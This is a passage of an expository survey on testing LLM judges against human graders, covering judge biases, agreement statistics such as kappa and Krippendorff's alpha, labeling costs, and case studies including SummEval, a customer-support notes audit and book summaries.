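# Evaluating LLM judges on open-ended tasks when expert labels are scarce

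## How an LLM judge is tested against human graders

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use LLM judges mainly for open-ended tasks, such as summarising an article, answering a patient's question or holding a conversation. These tasks have many acceptable outputs and no answer key, so a short program cannot grade them as it can a multiple-choice test. People can grade them, but they are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed using a strong language model in place of human graders in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and the practice has since become routine in research and industry.

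To test an LLM judge, researchers usually have people and the judge grade the same sample of outputs, then measure how closely the two sets of grades match. This is called judge validation, though some researchers call it meta-evaluation. A human label is a grade, choice or error mark that a person gives to one output. These labels are scarce on open-ended tasks because each one takes time and often requires a professional, and the people who produce them frequently disagree.

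### What the judge receives and returns

The simplest form of judge returns a score. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) used a typical prompt to grade the coherence of news summaries. It states the task, defines coherence, describes what each score from 1 to 5 means, lists the steps to follow, and then gives the article, the summary and a blank line for the score. Each of the other qualities they graded had its own prompt. The researchers averaged the five possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, and rounded the result, rather than using the digit the model wrote. For example, if the model assigned 60% to "4" and 40% to "5", the average would be 4.4, which rounds to 4.

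In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues point out that comparisons can reveal differences that scoring each answer separately would miss, but that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so comparing ten systems requires 45 pairs.

Another form uses a rubric, a written list of criteria. The prompt in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) contains the user's request, the response and one criterion. The judge returns 1 if the response fully meets the criterion and 0 otherwise, with a short reason. It must ignore faults outside that criterion and take words such as "exactly" and "at least" literally. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) sorts rubric judges by whether they give a yes-or-no verdict or a rating from 0 to 10, whether they write a critique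 before the verdict, and whether they handle one criterion per call or all of them together. On open-ended tasks, judges commonly handle one criterion per call and write a critique before giving a yes-or-no verdict.

Any of these prompts can also include a reference answer, which is a good answer usually written by a person. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge a pair of answers to each of ten math questions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. A reference helps less on open-ended tasks, where a good output may look nothing like it.

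### Why open-ended outputs are hard to grade

Older automatic metrics depend entirely on such a reference. ROUGE, long the standard metric for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that an output shares with the reference. If the reference is "The council rejected the plan", then "Members voted the proposal down" shares only one word with it despite having the same meaning, while "The council accepted the plan" shares four of the five despite having the opposite meaning. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) describes a real case in which people preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of older, specialised systems in side-by-side tests, but automatic metrics scored the GPT-3 summaries far lower.

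One difficulty for human graders is that the qualities they want may conflict. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of coherence and informativeness, since a summary with more facts tends to read less smoothly. An overall grade then depends on how much weight the grader gives each quality, and the right weight depends on how the text will be used. Dai and colleagues note that graders give bullet-point news summaries low marks for coherence, though bullet points may work well on a news website.

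Graders can detect some errors only by checking the source. One summary that Haldar and colleagues reproduce says Paul Merson came on as a substitute for the football club Tottenham with seven minutes left. In the article, the substitute is Andros Townsend, and Merson is the columnist who mocked him for it. The sentence is clear and plausible, so a reader who had not seen the article would have no reason to doubt it. All three experts who checked the summary against the article gave it the lowest mark for factual consistency. Omissions are even harder to detect, because a grader has to know the source well enough to notice what the summary leaves out.

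Other errors take a specialist to detect. A layperson can judge whether medical advice is polite and readable, but not whether the dose is safe. Specialist knowledge doesn't always come with a degree. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work on gang-related material in which annotators familiar with gang life disagreed strongly with those who weren't.

### Known biases of LLM judges

A judge may also respond to features that have little to do with quality. The three most closely studied are the order of the two answers (position bias), their length (length or verbosity bias), and whether the judge's own model wrote one of them. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls a judge's preference for its own model's outputs particularly worrying because it can directly distort a comparison between models.

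Zheng and colleagues measured position bias by showing judges two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 24%. Their remedy, still in common use, is to run every comparison in both orders and record a tie unless the same answer wins both times. Position bias varies widely among newer judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 of them and found almost no position bias in Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the small model Qwen 3 8B favored one position, choosing it about 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B also gave nearly identical verdicts when they repeated the test, which shows that a judge can be consistent across runs and still be biased. In *Rating Roulette*, however, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran each judge three times with random sampling switched on, and even the most consistent one, a larger Qwen 3 model,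 gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61% of cases.

The evidence on whether LLM judges favour longer answers appears to conflict. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared answers with padded versions nearly three times as long, and found that Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini models clearly favoured the padded versions, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter ones. The padded pairs isolate the effect of length better, because ordinary answers of different lengths also differ in quality. Formatting had a larger effect in Soumik's study. Four of the five judges strongly favoured text with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content, whereas two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time.

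Zheng and colleagues had too little data in 2023 to conclude whether judges favor their own outputs, and Soumik found no uniform pattern. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests judges that grade images as well as text, found that they tended to score their own outputs higher. Using a judge from a different developer than the systems under test is a simple precaution. Bias tests of this kind can expose a fault, but researchers need human labels to measure how often the judge is right on a particular task.

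### How a validation study proceeds

Dai and colleagues divide testing an LLM judge into four decisions: which outputs to grade, which qualities to grade them on, how to collect the human judgements, and how to compare the LLM judge with them.

The outputs should come from the task the judge will be used for, and from systems of varied quality, so that the test shows whether the judge can tell good outputs from bad ones. Results from one domain carry over poorly to another. Dai and colleagues cite automatic metrics whose scores correlated with human grades at 0.45 to 0.59 on news but at roughly zero on biomedical text. LLM judges have the same weakness. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on a benchmark of human preferences but twentieth on one of objectively correct answers.

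Next, the researchers define each quality and give the people and the judge the same definition. Small differences in wording matter. Dai and colleagues found one definition of "consistency" that requires a summary to reproduce all the facts and another that requires only that the facts it contains be right. A summary with a serious omission could fail under the first and pass under the second.

The researchers then recruit graders, who may be domain experts with the training the task requires or crowd workers paid for small tasks through an online platform. This choice can determine whether the judge appears to agree with humans. In SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news summaries, three experts and five crowd workers graded every summary. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with both groups and found correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with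 the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers. A claim that a judge "agrees with humans" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who the graders were.

At least two people should grade each output independently, so that researchers can measure inter-rater agreement, which is how much the graders agree. Many studies then merge the grades into one consensus label by taking the majority or the median, or by letting the graders discuss their differences. Finally, the LLM judge grades the same outputs. In the workflow that Chehbouni and colleagues describe, developers try several models and prompts before settling on one. They should do this on a separate portion of the labels, because a prompt adjusted to fit a set of labels will look better on that set than on new outputs.

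### The statistics of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of outputs to which the judge and the human give the same grade. It is easy to understand but can mislead badly when one grade is much more common than the other. In the invented table below, an expert and a judge each grade 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable.

| | Judge: acceptable | Judge: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
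| Expert: acceptable | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Expert: unacceptable | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers out of 100. Yet the judge passed every one of the five answers that the expert rejected. Cohen's kappa exposes the failure by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from two graders who label at random at these same rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two random graders would both say "acceptable" with probability 0.95 × 0.95 and both say "unacceptable" with probability 0.05 × 0.05, so p_e is 0.905. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. Haldar and Hockenmaier use the same proportions to warn against percent agreement, and real data come close to them. On SummEval, the median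 expert grade for fluency was 5 out of 5 for 86% of the summaries, so a judge that always printed 5 would match the experts 86% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

When one label dominates, a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply even if the graders agree on nearly every output, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement beside it. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) mentions a study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59, and a reader needs both figures to interpret either. Both must also be calculated on the same outputs. Norman and colleagues warn that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, corresponds to a kappa near 0.48. Yet with the chance agreement they give, one third, 85% would yield a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the gap between 0.78 and 0.48 probably comes from ties,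 since their percent agreement leaves out every pair that the human called a tie. For yes-or-no criteria, some studies also report macro F1, which gives the rarer verdict equal weight.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same correction more generally. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, define it in terms of disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

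Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement between grades of the same output with the disagreement expected between grades drawn at random from the whole set. It can handle more than two graders and missing grades. It also suits rating scales, because it can count a gap between 1 and 5 as worse than a gap between 4 and 5. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) prefers it to kappa and correlation for this purpose. Haldar and Hockenmaier give 0.8 as the usual threshold for good agreement, but human graders on open-ended tasks often fall below it.

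Rank correlation measures how closely two graders agree on the order of the outputs. Kendall's version counts the pairs of outputs that both graders order the same way, subtracts the pairs they order in opposite ways, and divides by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. Spearman's version is the correlation between the two graders' ranks. Both ignore how high or low the grades are, as a second invented table shows.

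| Summary | Expert's grade | Judge's grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 |

The judge and the expert produce the same ranking, so the rank correlation is a perfect 1. But they never give the same grade, and alpha, which here measures disagreement by squared differences, is exactly 0.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in numerical grades that comes from the outputs rather than from the graders. Here, the absolute-agreement version counts the judge's strictness as error and gives 0.33, while the consistency version ignores any constant difference and gives 1, so readers can learn little from an ICC if the paper doesn't name the version. Researchers often use ICC to check the human grades themselves. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports one ICC for a single reviewer and another for the average of several, and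 uses them as the ceiling for interpreting agreement between judge and reviewers.

Some real judges are like those in the second table. On SummEval's fluency grades, the two judges that Haldar and colleagues tested matched the experts on only 13% and 25% of summaries, mostly because they graded too low, and alpha was negative for both. Their unrounded scores still ordered the summaries somewhat as the experts did, with Kendall correlations of 0.25 and 0.30. The low grades may be partly due to the prompt, which instructed the judges to penalise capitalisation errors, although every summary in the set is in lower case. *Judging the Judges* (2025), a collection of machine-made relevance grades for search results, found judges that ranked search systems similarly but graded well above or below the human level. Of the 54 judges in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 passed a threshold for correlation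 with human grades, but only 27 of these also came close enough to human graders on kappa.

A judge that is too strict can still show a developer which of two systems is better, as long as it is equally strict towards both. With a pass mark, the same strictness fails work that deserves to pass. Human labels can partly correct this. When Haldar and colleagues used 1,280 of the labelled summaries to map each judge's scores onto the experts' scale, alpha for fluency rose from −0.42 to 0.29 for one judge and from −0.11 to 0.29 for the other.

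Researchers also compute correlations at different levels, which Dai and colleagues call the system level and the summary level. At the system level, they average each system's grades over all the source texts, then correlate the judge's averages with the human averages. At the summary level, they correlate the judge's and humans' grades for the different summaries of each text, then average the correlations over the texts. Errors on single outputs tend to cancel out in the system averages, so a judge can rank systems well but grade individual outputs poorly.

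### Why a judge can agree with a panel more than its members agree with each other

Many studies report that their judge agrees with the human consensus more often than the humans agree among themselves. This can happen when the judge is only as accurate as each human, so it doesn't show that the judge is better. Suppose that three graders and a judge answer a yes-or-no question about each output, and that each of them is right 80% of the time, independently of the others.

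| Event | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two graders agree | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 | 68% |
| The majority of three is right | 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 | 89.6% |
| The judge agrees with the majority | 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 | 73.8% |

The judge agrees with the majority about six percentage points more often than with a single grader because voting removes some of the graders' individual mistakes. With a larger panel, this agreement rises towards 80%, the judge's own accuracy. Nakamura and colleagues measured the effect on texts from 14 political science studies, which three doctoral students and 13 language models had classified. Replacing the individual students with their majority vote raised the models' alpha by 0.08 on average. Using the models' majority vote instead raised it by 0.07, so the gain depends little on whether students or models vote.

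The same arithmetic can show when voting doesn't fully explain a judge's higher agreement with the majority. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments. Pairs of people agreed 56% of the time, and the judge agreed with the human majority 72% of the time. Under the assumptions above, graders who agree 56% of the time are each right about 67% of the time. A judge no better than they are could agree with the majority at most 67% of the time, however large the panel. Voting can therefore explain most of the 16-point gap, but apparently not all of it.

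A fairer test measures the judge and each expert against the same kind of reference. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial reasoning, compared its judges with each of two experts separately. The best judges reached an average kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, and the experts reached 0.59 with each other. Haldar and colleagues instead compared each expert with the median of the other two, and the judge with the median of all three. This still favours the judge a little, because a median of three is steadier than a median of two.

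The weakest assumption is that errors are independent. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagree most on the texts that people also disagree about, which suggests that some outputs are ambiguous. Shared mistakes are more dangerous because agreement statistics can't reveal them. If neither the graders nor the judge can recognise an unsafe dose, for example, they will all agree that the answer is fine.

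### What a set of labels costs

The basic price of a set of human labels is a product of four numbers:

cost = outputs × graders per output × hours per grade × hourly rate

Suppose three physicians each grade 200 answers, spend 15 minutes on each, and charge $120 an hour. The grading would take 150 hours and cost $18,000, plus the cost of recruiting the physicians, training them on the rubric and settling their disagreements. Running the LLM judge costs almost nothing by comparison. Soumik paid between 0.1 and 1.5 cents per comparison with the set-ups he recommends, although long medical records would cost more to process.

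Cheaper graders usually deliver labels sooner, too. Dai and colleagues describe a team that collected 7,000 labels from crowd workers in one day and then needed about ten days to get 4,200 from three students. But crowd labels are often less reliable, and on a specialist task they may not measure the right thing.

The other ways to save money also have drawbacks. Grading fewer outputs widens the margin of error. Using one physician per answer would cut the hypothetical bill to $6,000, but the study could no longer measure how much physicians agree with one another, leaving no human figure to compare with the judge's score. A compromise is to have all three physicians grade 50 of the answers and one physician grade each of the remaining 150, for a total of 300 grades and $9,000.

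## Short summaries graded by experts, crowd workers and auditors

People disagree when grading short summaries, so an LLM judge could match SummEval's experts but not its crowd workers. They disagree even though short summaries should be among the easiest open-ended outputs to grade, since a person can read the source and the summary in a few minutes.

### How people graded SummEval

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) built *SummEval* to test automatic metrics such as ROUGE. Researchers later adopted it for LLM judges, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) calls it a key reference for validating them. Fabbri and colleagues drew 100 articles at random from CNN/DailyMail, a standard set of news stories, and obtained a summary of each from 16 systems published between 2017 and 2019. Eight people graded each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

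- Coherence: the sentences build into an organised whole.
- Consistency: the article supports every statement in the summary.
- Fluency: each sentence is well formed.
- Relevance: the summary keeps the important content and leaves out the rest.

Graders saw the article next to five summaries at a time. One was always the reference summary that came with the article, so that every group of five had a common point of comparison.

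Five of the eight graders were crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. They needed at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 97% approval rate, and earned about $12 an hour. The other three were experts in automatic summarisation rather than editors or journalists. Two had written conference papers on the subject and one an undergraduate thesis, so they knew how summarisation systems fail.

In the first round, the experts agreed with each other less than the crowd workers did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.49. Fabbri and colleagues then asked the experts to reconsider grades that were far apart. If one expert's grade was more than two points from another's while the other two were within a point of each other, only the outlier reconsidered. If the gap was that large but there was no clear outlier, all three did. They could see one another's grades while they reconsidered, and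 alpha rose to 0.71.

The second round probably removed many careless mistakes. But 0.71 doesn't measure how well three people agree when they work alone, and Fabbri and colleagues acknowledged that showing the grades could pull everyone towards the average. An LLM judge normally grades without seeing what the experts decided, so the first-round figure of 0.41 is the closer human comparison, even though the second-round grades make the better standard.

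### What the crowd workers missed

Fabbri and colleagues averaged the experts' grades and the crowd workers' grades for each summary, and the correlation between the two averages was close to zero. Three summaries of the same story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover show how this happened.

| Summary | Quality | Experts' average | Crowd workers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
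| Accurate and well written | All four | 5.0 | 3.4 to 3.8 |
| States that the incident "was caught on a manhole cover" | Consistency | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Accurate, but repeats the word "camera" three times in a row | Fluency | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| The same summary | Consistency | 5.0 | 3.2 |

The crowd workers gave middling grades to good and bad summaries alike. They also marked the repetitive summary down for factual accuracy, even though its facts were right. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that the workers formed one overall impression of each summary, which influenced all four grades.

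A later analysis by Haldar and Hockenmaier fits that explanation. The crowd workers' alpha was nearly the same on every quality, between 0.48 and 0.51, while their agreement with the experts never exceeded 0.25. The workers were evidently responding to something in common, but not to what the experts saw. A team choosing graders by first-round agreement alone would have chosen the crowd workers.

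The reference summaries also scored poorly. Experts gave them an average of 3.26 for coherence, below most of the 16 systems, because many were bullet points strung together. Some contained links or teasers for other stories, which lowered their scores for consistency and relevance. A judge that used these references would be comparing other summaries with texts the experts considered mediocre.

### Why 1,600 summaries carry less information than the number suggests

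The 1,600 summaries aren't 1,600 independent tests of a judge. An article with a confusing chronology may trip the judge on all 16 of its summaries, and a system with an odd style may trip it on all 100 of that system's. Survey statisticians use a simple formula for the first kind of overlap:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of summaries, m is the number per article, and r is the correlation between the judge's errors on summaries of the same article. If r were 0.2, the 1,600 summaries would provide as much information about the judge's error rate as 400 independent ones, since 1,600 / (1 + 15 × 0.2) = 400. The figure would be lower still because the same systems recur across articles.

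The problem is worse when ranking systems, because there are only 16 averages to compare. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) treats any correlation between such averages as an estimate of what researchers would find on other articles and systems of the same kind, and attaches a confidence interval to it. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reports a 95% interval of −0.09 to 0.84 on SummEval for ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, so the metric could be nearly worthless or very good.

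The same paper offers a partial remedy, which is to have the metric score every system on the whole test set, not just on the 100 articles whose summaries people graded. This makes the metric's averages steadier, and it narrowed the intervals on SummEval by 51% on average. The same approach should work for an LLM judge and requires no new human labels.

The gap between system-level and summary-level results can also be large. *HaRiM+* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested a metric that scores a summary by the probability a summarisation model assigns to its words. On coherence, its Kendall correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.32 for single summaries and 0.82 for systems. These correlations mean that the metric ordered roughly two in three pairs of single summaries as the experts did, and about 109 of the 120 possible pairs of the 16 systems.

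Averaging doesn't always help this much. On consistency, the same metric scored 0.25 for both single summaries and system averages, probably because most systems averaged above 4.8 out of 5, which left few real differences to rank. A developer choosing between two models can rely on system-level results, but one who wants to catch bad summaries before users see them needs the figures for single summaries.

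### LLM judges on SummEval since 2023

G-Eval, published in 2023, was an early LLM judge for summaries. According to Haldar and Hockenmaier, it had GPT-4 reason step by step, sampled 20 scores for each summary and combined them into one. Its developers reported that its scores correlated more strongly with human grades than conventional metrics did.

Haldar and Hockenmaier used alpha instead when they tested three open-weight judges in 2025, and found that the results depended heavily on which quality the judges rated. The best agreement with experts was 0.73, on consistency. On fluency, agreement was low and sometimes negative. The experts' agreement with one another varied almost as much, with an alpha of 0.80 on consistency, 0.59 on fluency and 0.40 on relevance. The overall figure of 0.71 doesn't show these differences.

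The two newer judges that Haldar and colleagues tested in 2026, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, show a similar pattern. Their alphas against the median expert grade were, respectively, 0.50 and 0.59 on coherence, 0.64 and 0.53 on consistency, and 0.48 and 0.52 on relevance, and both were negative on fluency. The judges agreed with the expert median on relevance more closely than the experts agreed with each other, though comparison with a median favours the judge. They agreed with the median on consistency much less than the experts agreed with each other. The consistency result is more serious because factual errors do the most harm and the experts agreed most about them.

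The judges' internal activations may have contained more information about summary quality than their scores did. Haldar and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict the expert grade from each judge's activations, and these beat the judge's own score in seven of eight cases. However, the training took 1,280 labelled summaries, so the method offers little to a team short of labels. The random split also put summaries of the same article, and summaries by the same system, in both the training and test sets, so a classifier could have gained some of its accuracy by identifying the system and predicting its usual grade.

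Results from different papers are hard to compare because the LLM judges receive different instructions. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* examined the fluency prompts in three papers and found that one paper gave no definition of fluency, one used its own, and one used the original definition but added irrelevant material. LLM judges also see one or two summaries at a time, whereas the human graders saw five side by side.

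Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, tried to separate the quality of a summary from the habits of its graders. They had 17 open-weight models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, grade all 1,600 summaries. Then they fitted a Rasch model, a type of statistical model from educational testing, to the human grades and again to the judges' grades:

log(P(c + 1) / P(c)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ

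The left side compares the probability of a grade with that of the grade just below it. On the right, θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the strictness of the grader, δ is how hard it is to get high grades on the dimension being graded (fluency, for example), and τ is the difficulty of the step between the two grades. If the right side equals 0, the two grades are equally likely. If it equals 1, the higher grade is about 2.7 times as likely. Because ρ accounts for strictness separately from quality, a strict grader no longer makes a summary look worse than it is.

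Some grades still differ from what the model predicts. Cong and colleagues averaged the size of these gaps for each summary and dimension to measure how hard the summary was to grade on that dimension. They then compared people and judges on both measures.

| Human graders | LLM judges | Correlation on quality | Correlation on difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | All 17 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| All eight | The seven largest | 0.41 | 0.04 |
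| The three experts | The seven largest | 0.69 | 0.09 |

The choice of human graders affected the correlation on quality more here than the choice of models did. Dropping the crowd workers raised it from 0.41 to 0.69, while dropping the ten smallest judges barely changed it, even though those judges were very weak.

The correlation on difficulty stayed close to zero throughout. Judges had relatively more trouble with consistency, and people with coherence. Cong and colleagues suggest that checking facts against the article is hard for a model, while judging coherence depends more on people's taste. Their measure of difficulty is only rough, because it also picks up faults in the statistical model. The near-zero correlation is also in some tension with the finding by Nakamura and colleagues that models disagreed most on the political texts that people disagreed about. However, the tasks differ,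 and Nakamura and colleagues studied disagreement without first removing the effects of quality and strictness.

If the result holds for stronger judges, a developer can't find the summaries a judge grades poorly by looking for ones people disagree on. Cong and colleagues tried to predict which grades would be easy for people but hard for judges, using features such as article length and the number of digits in the summary. Given one such case and one other, their classifier picked the right one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier is too inaccurate to decide which summaries a person should check.

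### What grades of old summaries say about current models

Fabbri and colleagues built SummEval partly because the older collections contained grades for summaries from weaker systems than those in use by 2020. They warned that a metric that did well on the older summaries might do badly on newer ones, an objection that now applies to SummEval too.

SummEval's summaries contain errors that current models rarely make, such as "camera camera camera", and a judge gets credit for noticing them. The best systems of 2019 already averaged about 4.9 out of 5 for both consistency and fluency, so even much better summaries could hardly have scored higher. Results on SummEval are therefore weak evidence of whether a judge can tell a good modern summary from a slightly better one.

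Many of the older systems also mostly copied text from the article. One took the first three sentences, and the experts gave it average scores of 4.98 for consistency and 4.16 for coherence, among the highest in the study. Fabbri and colleagues found that a crude measure of copying, based on the length of the copied passages, had a Kendall correlation of 0.65 with the experts' ranking of systems on consistency. Only two of the automatic metrics they tested did better. A judge that only rewarded copied text would therefore look competent on SummEval, but it could mark down an accurate paraphrase.

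The grades may also be in the training data of newer judges, since they have been public for years. SummEval is still useful for studying how judges and different groups of people differ in their grading, because few collections have so many grades per summary. But a good result on it is weak evidence that a judge can grade the summaries people read today. Testing that requires labels on those summaries.

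### A customer-support audit with one expert's labels

*Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Airbnb that writes notes on customer support conversations so that the next staff member can take over a case. For 522 cases, an expert auditor decided whether the notes covered the customer's issue, recorded what the staff member had promised to do, and were true to the conversation. A GPT-4o judge and the company's human annotators answered the same questions, and the annotators' answer was the majority over three passes.

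The judge agreed with the auditor more than the annotators did on nearly every measure, and worked about 15 times faster. Wu and colleagues report precision (the share of a grader's flags that were right), recall (the share of the auditor's flags that the grader also raised), and F1, which combines the two and is high only when both are high. The judge's F1 was 0.73 against 0.64 for the annotators on the customer's issue, 0.47 against 0.33 on promises, and 0.53 against 0.39 on truthfulness.

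These figures rest on very few faulty notes. Working backwards from the published ratios gives approximately the following counts.

| Fault in the notes | Found by the auditor | Judge: found / false alarms | Annotators: found / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's issue | 27 | 16 / 1 | 17 / 9 |
| Promise by staff | 12 | 7 / 11 | 4 / 8 |
| Truthfulness | 22 | 16 / 23 | 10 / 20 |

The judge leads the annotators on promises only because it found three more faults, and it also raised three more false alarms. Its clearest advantage is on the customer's issue, where it raised one false alarm and the annotators raised nine. Accuracy doesn't help in comparing them, because a grader that never flagged anything would have been right on about 97% of cases about promises and 95% about truthfulness, while the judge was right on 96.5% and 93.5%.

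A single auditor's labels also can't show how often a second auditor would have decided differently. The guidelines leave much to judgement. For example, the notes should contain only the "key info" that the next member of staff needs, and two experienced people could disagree about what that is. With so few recorded faults, even a few labelling errors can have a large effect on the results. If the auditor were wrong on only 2% of the roughly 455 cases that counted towards the question about promises, about nine labels would be wrong, compared with 12 recorded faults.

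The study shows that the judge followed this auditor's reading of the guidelines more closely than the annotators did. For a company whose auditor sets the standard, that may be what matters. The study doesn't establish that the judge is more accurate than people, because the annotators may have been right in some cases where they disagreed with the auditor.

In the same paper, human annotators scored notes from an earlier version of the system between 0.88 and 0.92 for truthfulness, depending on the language, while the LLM judge gave that version 0.995. The samples and exact questions probably differed, but the judge may have missed errors that people report.

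### Marking errors in hotel descriptions

Asking graders to mark the exact words that are wrong might avoid vague scores. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, tried this on hotel highlights, which are one-sentence advertisements that a language model writes from a longer description. Graders marked anything that contradicted the description, took it out of context or couldn't be checked against it.

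The researchers ran three pilot studies, hired native English speakers with good approval ratings, and paid a bonus to anyone who passed two attention checks. One check paired a hotel in Dubai with a highlight about views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the 124 workers passed. The exercise cost nearly £800 for 496 highlights, each marked by two people, or about 80 pence per person per highlight. When the researchers examined 60 of the passages marked as wrong, 32 contained no error. They suspect that workers marked a fact as wrong when they couldn't find it quickly in the description.

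Schmidtová and colleagues used F1 to measure the overlap between two sets of marks, treating one set as correct and counting any shared words as a match.

| Comparison | Longer descriptions | Shorter descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| One group of people with the other | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o with each group | 0.19 and 0.26 | 0.27 and 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 with each group | 0.16 and 0.16 | 0.20 and 0.23 |

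The people's annotations overlapped little, and even less when the type of error also had to match, with F1 falling to 0.20 on longer descriptions and 0.11 on shorter ones. The models' annotations generally overlapped with people's even less. Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that no model reached the human level, but on shorter descriptions GPT-4o matched each group about as well as the groups matched each other. This was partly because it marked 298 errors, while the two groups marked 144 and 161, and the researchers found many of its reasons nonsensical. A third model, o3-mini, marked only a few errors, which were real, but missed most of the others.

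Low overlap with these workers is weak evidence against a judge, since about half the marks that the researchers checked were wrong. More graders per text would help. For an earlier set of 120 highlights, Schmidtová and colleagues had about 20 usable answers per highlight, enough to calculate the share of people who saw an invented claim. That share correlated at 0.63 with a very simple metric, the proportion of the highlight's words that also appear in the description. On the newer set, with only two people per highlight, the same metric correlated at 0.17 with the number of people who marked an error. The two sets differ in other ways, but part of the drop probably comes from the labels, because two unreliable graders can't separate a doubtful highlight from a plainly false one.

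## Book summaries graded by people who have read the book

Grading a book summary requires no professional licence, but the grader may have to read a whole novel first. Checking a news summary against its article takes only a few minutes. The 67 books in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) average about 98,600 words, or 127,000 tokens. A book of that length takes about six and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute.

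*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers that tested systems on summaries of 150 words or more, and found that 73% had no human grades for summaries of that length. In twenty papers, researchers complained that such grading was slow, difficult or expensive.

### Grading small units, and only part of each summary

Krishna and colleagues looked for cheaper and more consistent ways to grade summaries of biomedical articles and of science fiction stories about 5,000 words long. To find competent graders, they first took clauses from story summaries, planted errors in half of them by swapping names or adding negations, and asked candidates which clauses the story supported. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers were right 62% of the time and freelancers with professional writing experience 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. The freelancers charged $15 to $16.50 an hour,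 not much more than the roughly $12 that SummEval's crowd workers earned. Planting errors saves labeling work because the researchers already know the right answers, but a swapped name is probably easier to spot than many of the mistakes a model makes.

Krishna and colleagues mainly advise grading small units. Most earlier studies asked for one score for the whole summary. Krishna and colleagues instead split each sentence into clauses at conjunctions and punctuation, asked graders whether the source supported each clause, and used the share of supported clauses as the score. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between graders of the same summary fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the biomedical articles. Some of this improvement comes from averaging over many clauses. Both methods ranked the summarisation systems in the same order. All clauses count equally,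 so a wrong street name lowers the score as much as a wrong ending.

They also suggest grading only a random part of each summary. Researchers have since done the same with clinical answers. Scores from half the units had a Kendall correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with scores from all of them, but the standard deviation between graders rose by 30–40%. With 30% of the units or fewer, the biomedical scores varied more than whole-summary scores.

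Grading half of a summary's units doesn't halve the work, because the grader still has to read the source. In one test, graders took a median of 116 seconds per unit for the first five units of a summary, compared with 41 seconds per unit overall. Highlighting relevant source sentences sped up the first few units but made no difference to accuracy, and most graders said they still had to read the whole text. For books, the share of time saved is even smaller. If a novel takes six and a half hours to read and its summary takes two hours to grade, grading half the summary saves one hour out of eight and a half.

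### Grading coherence without the book

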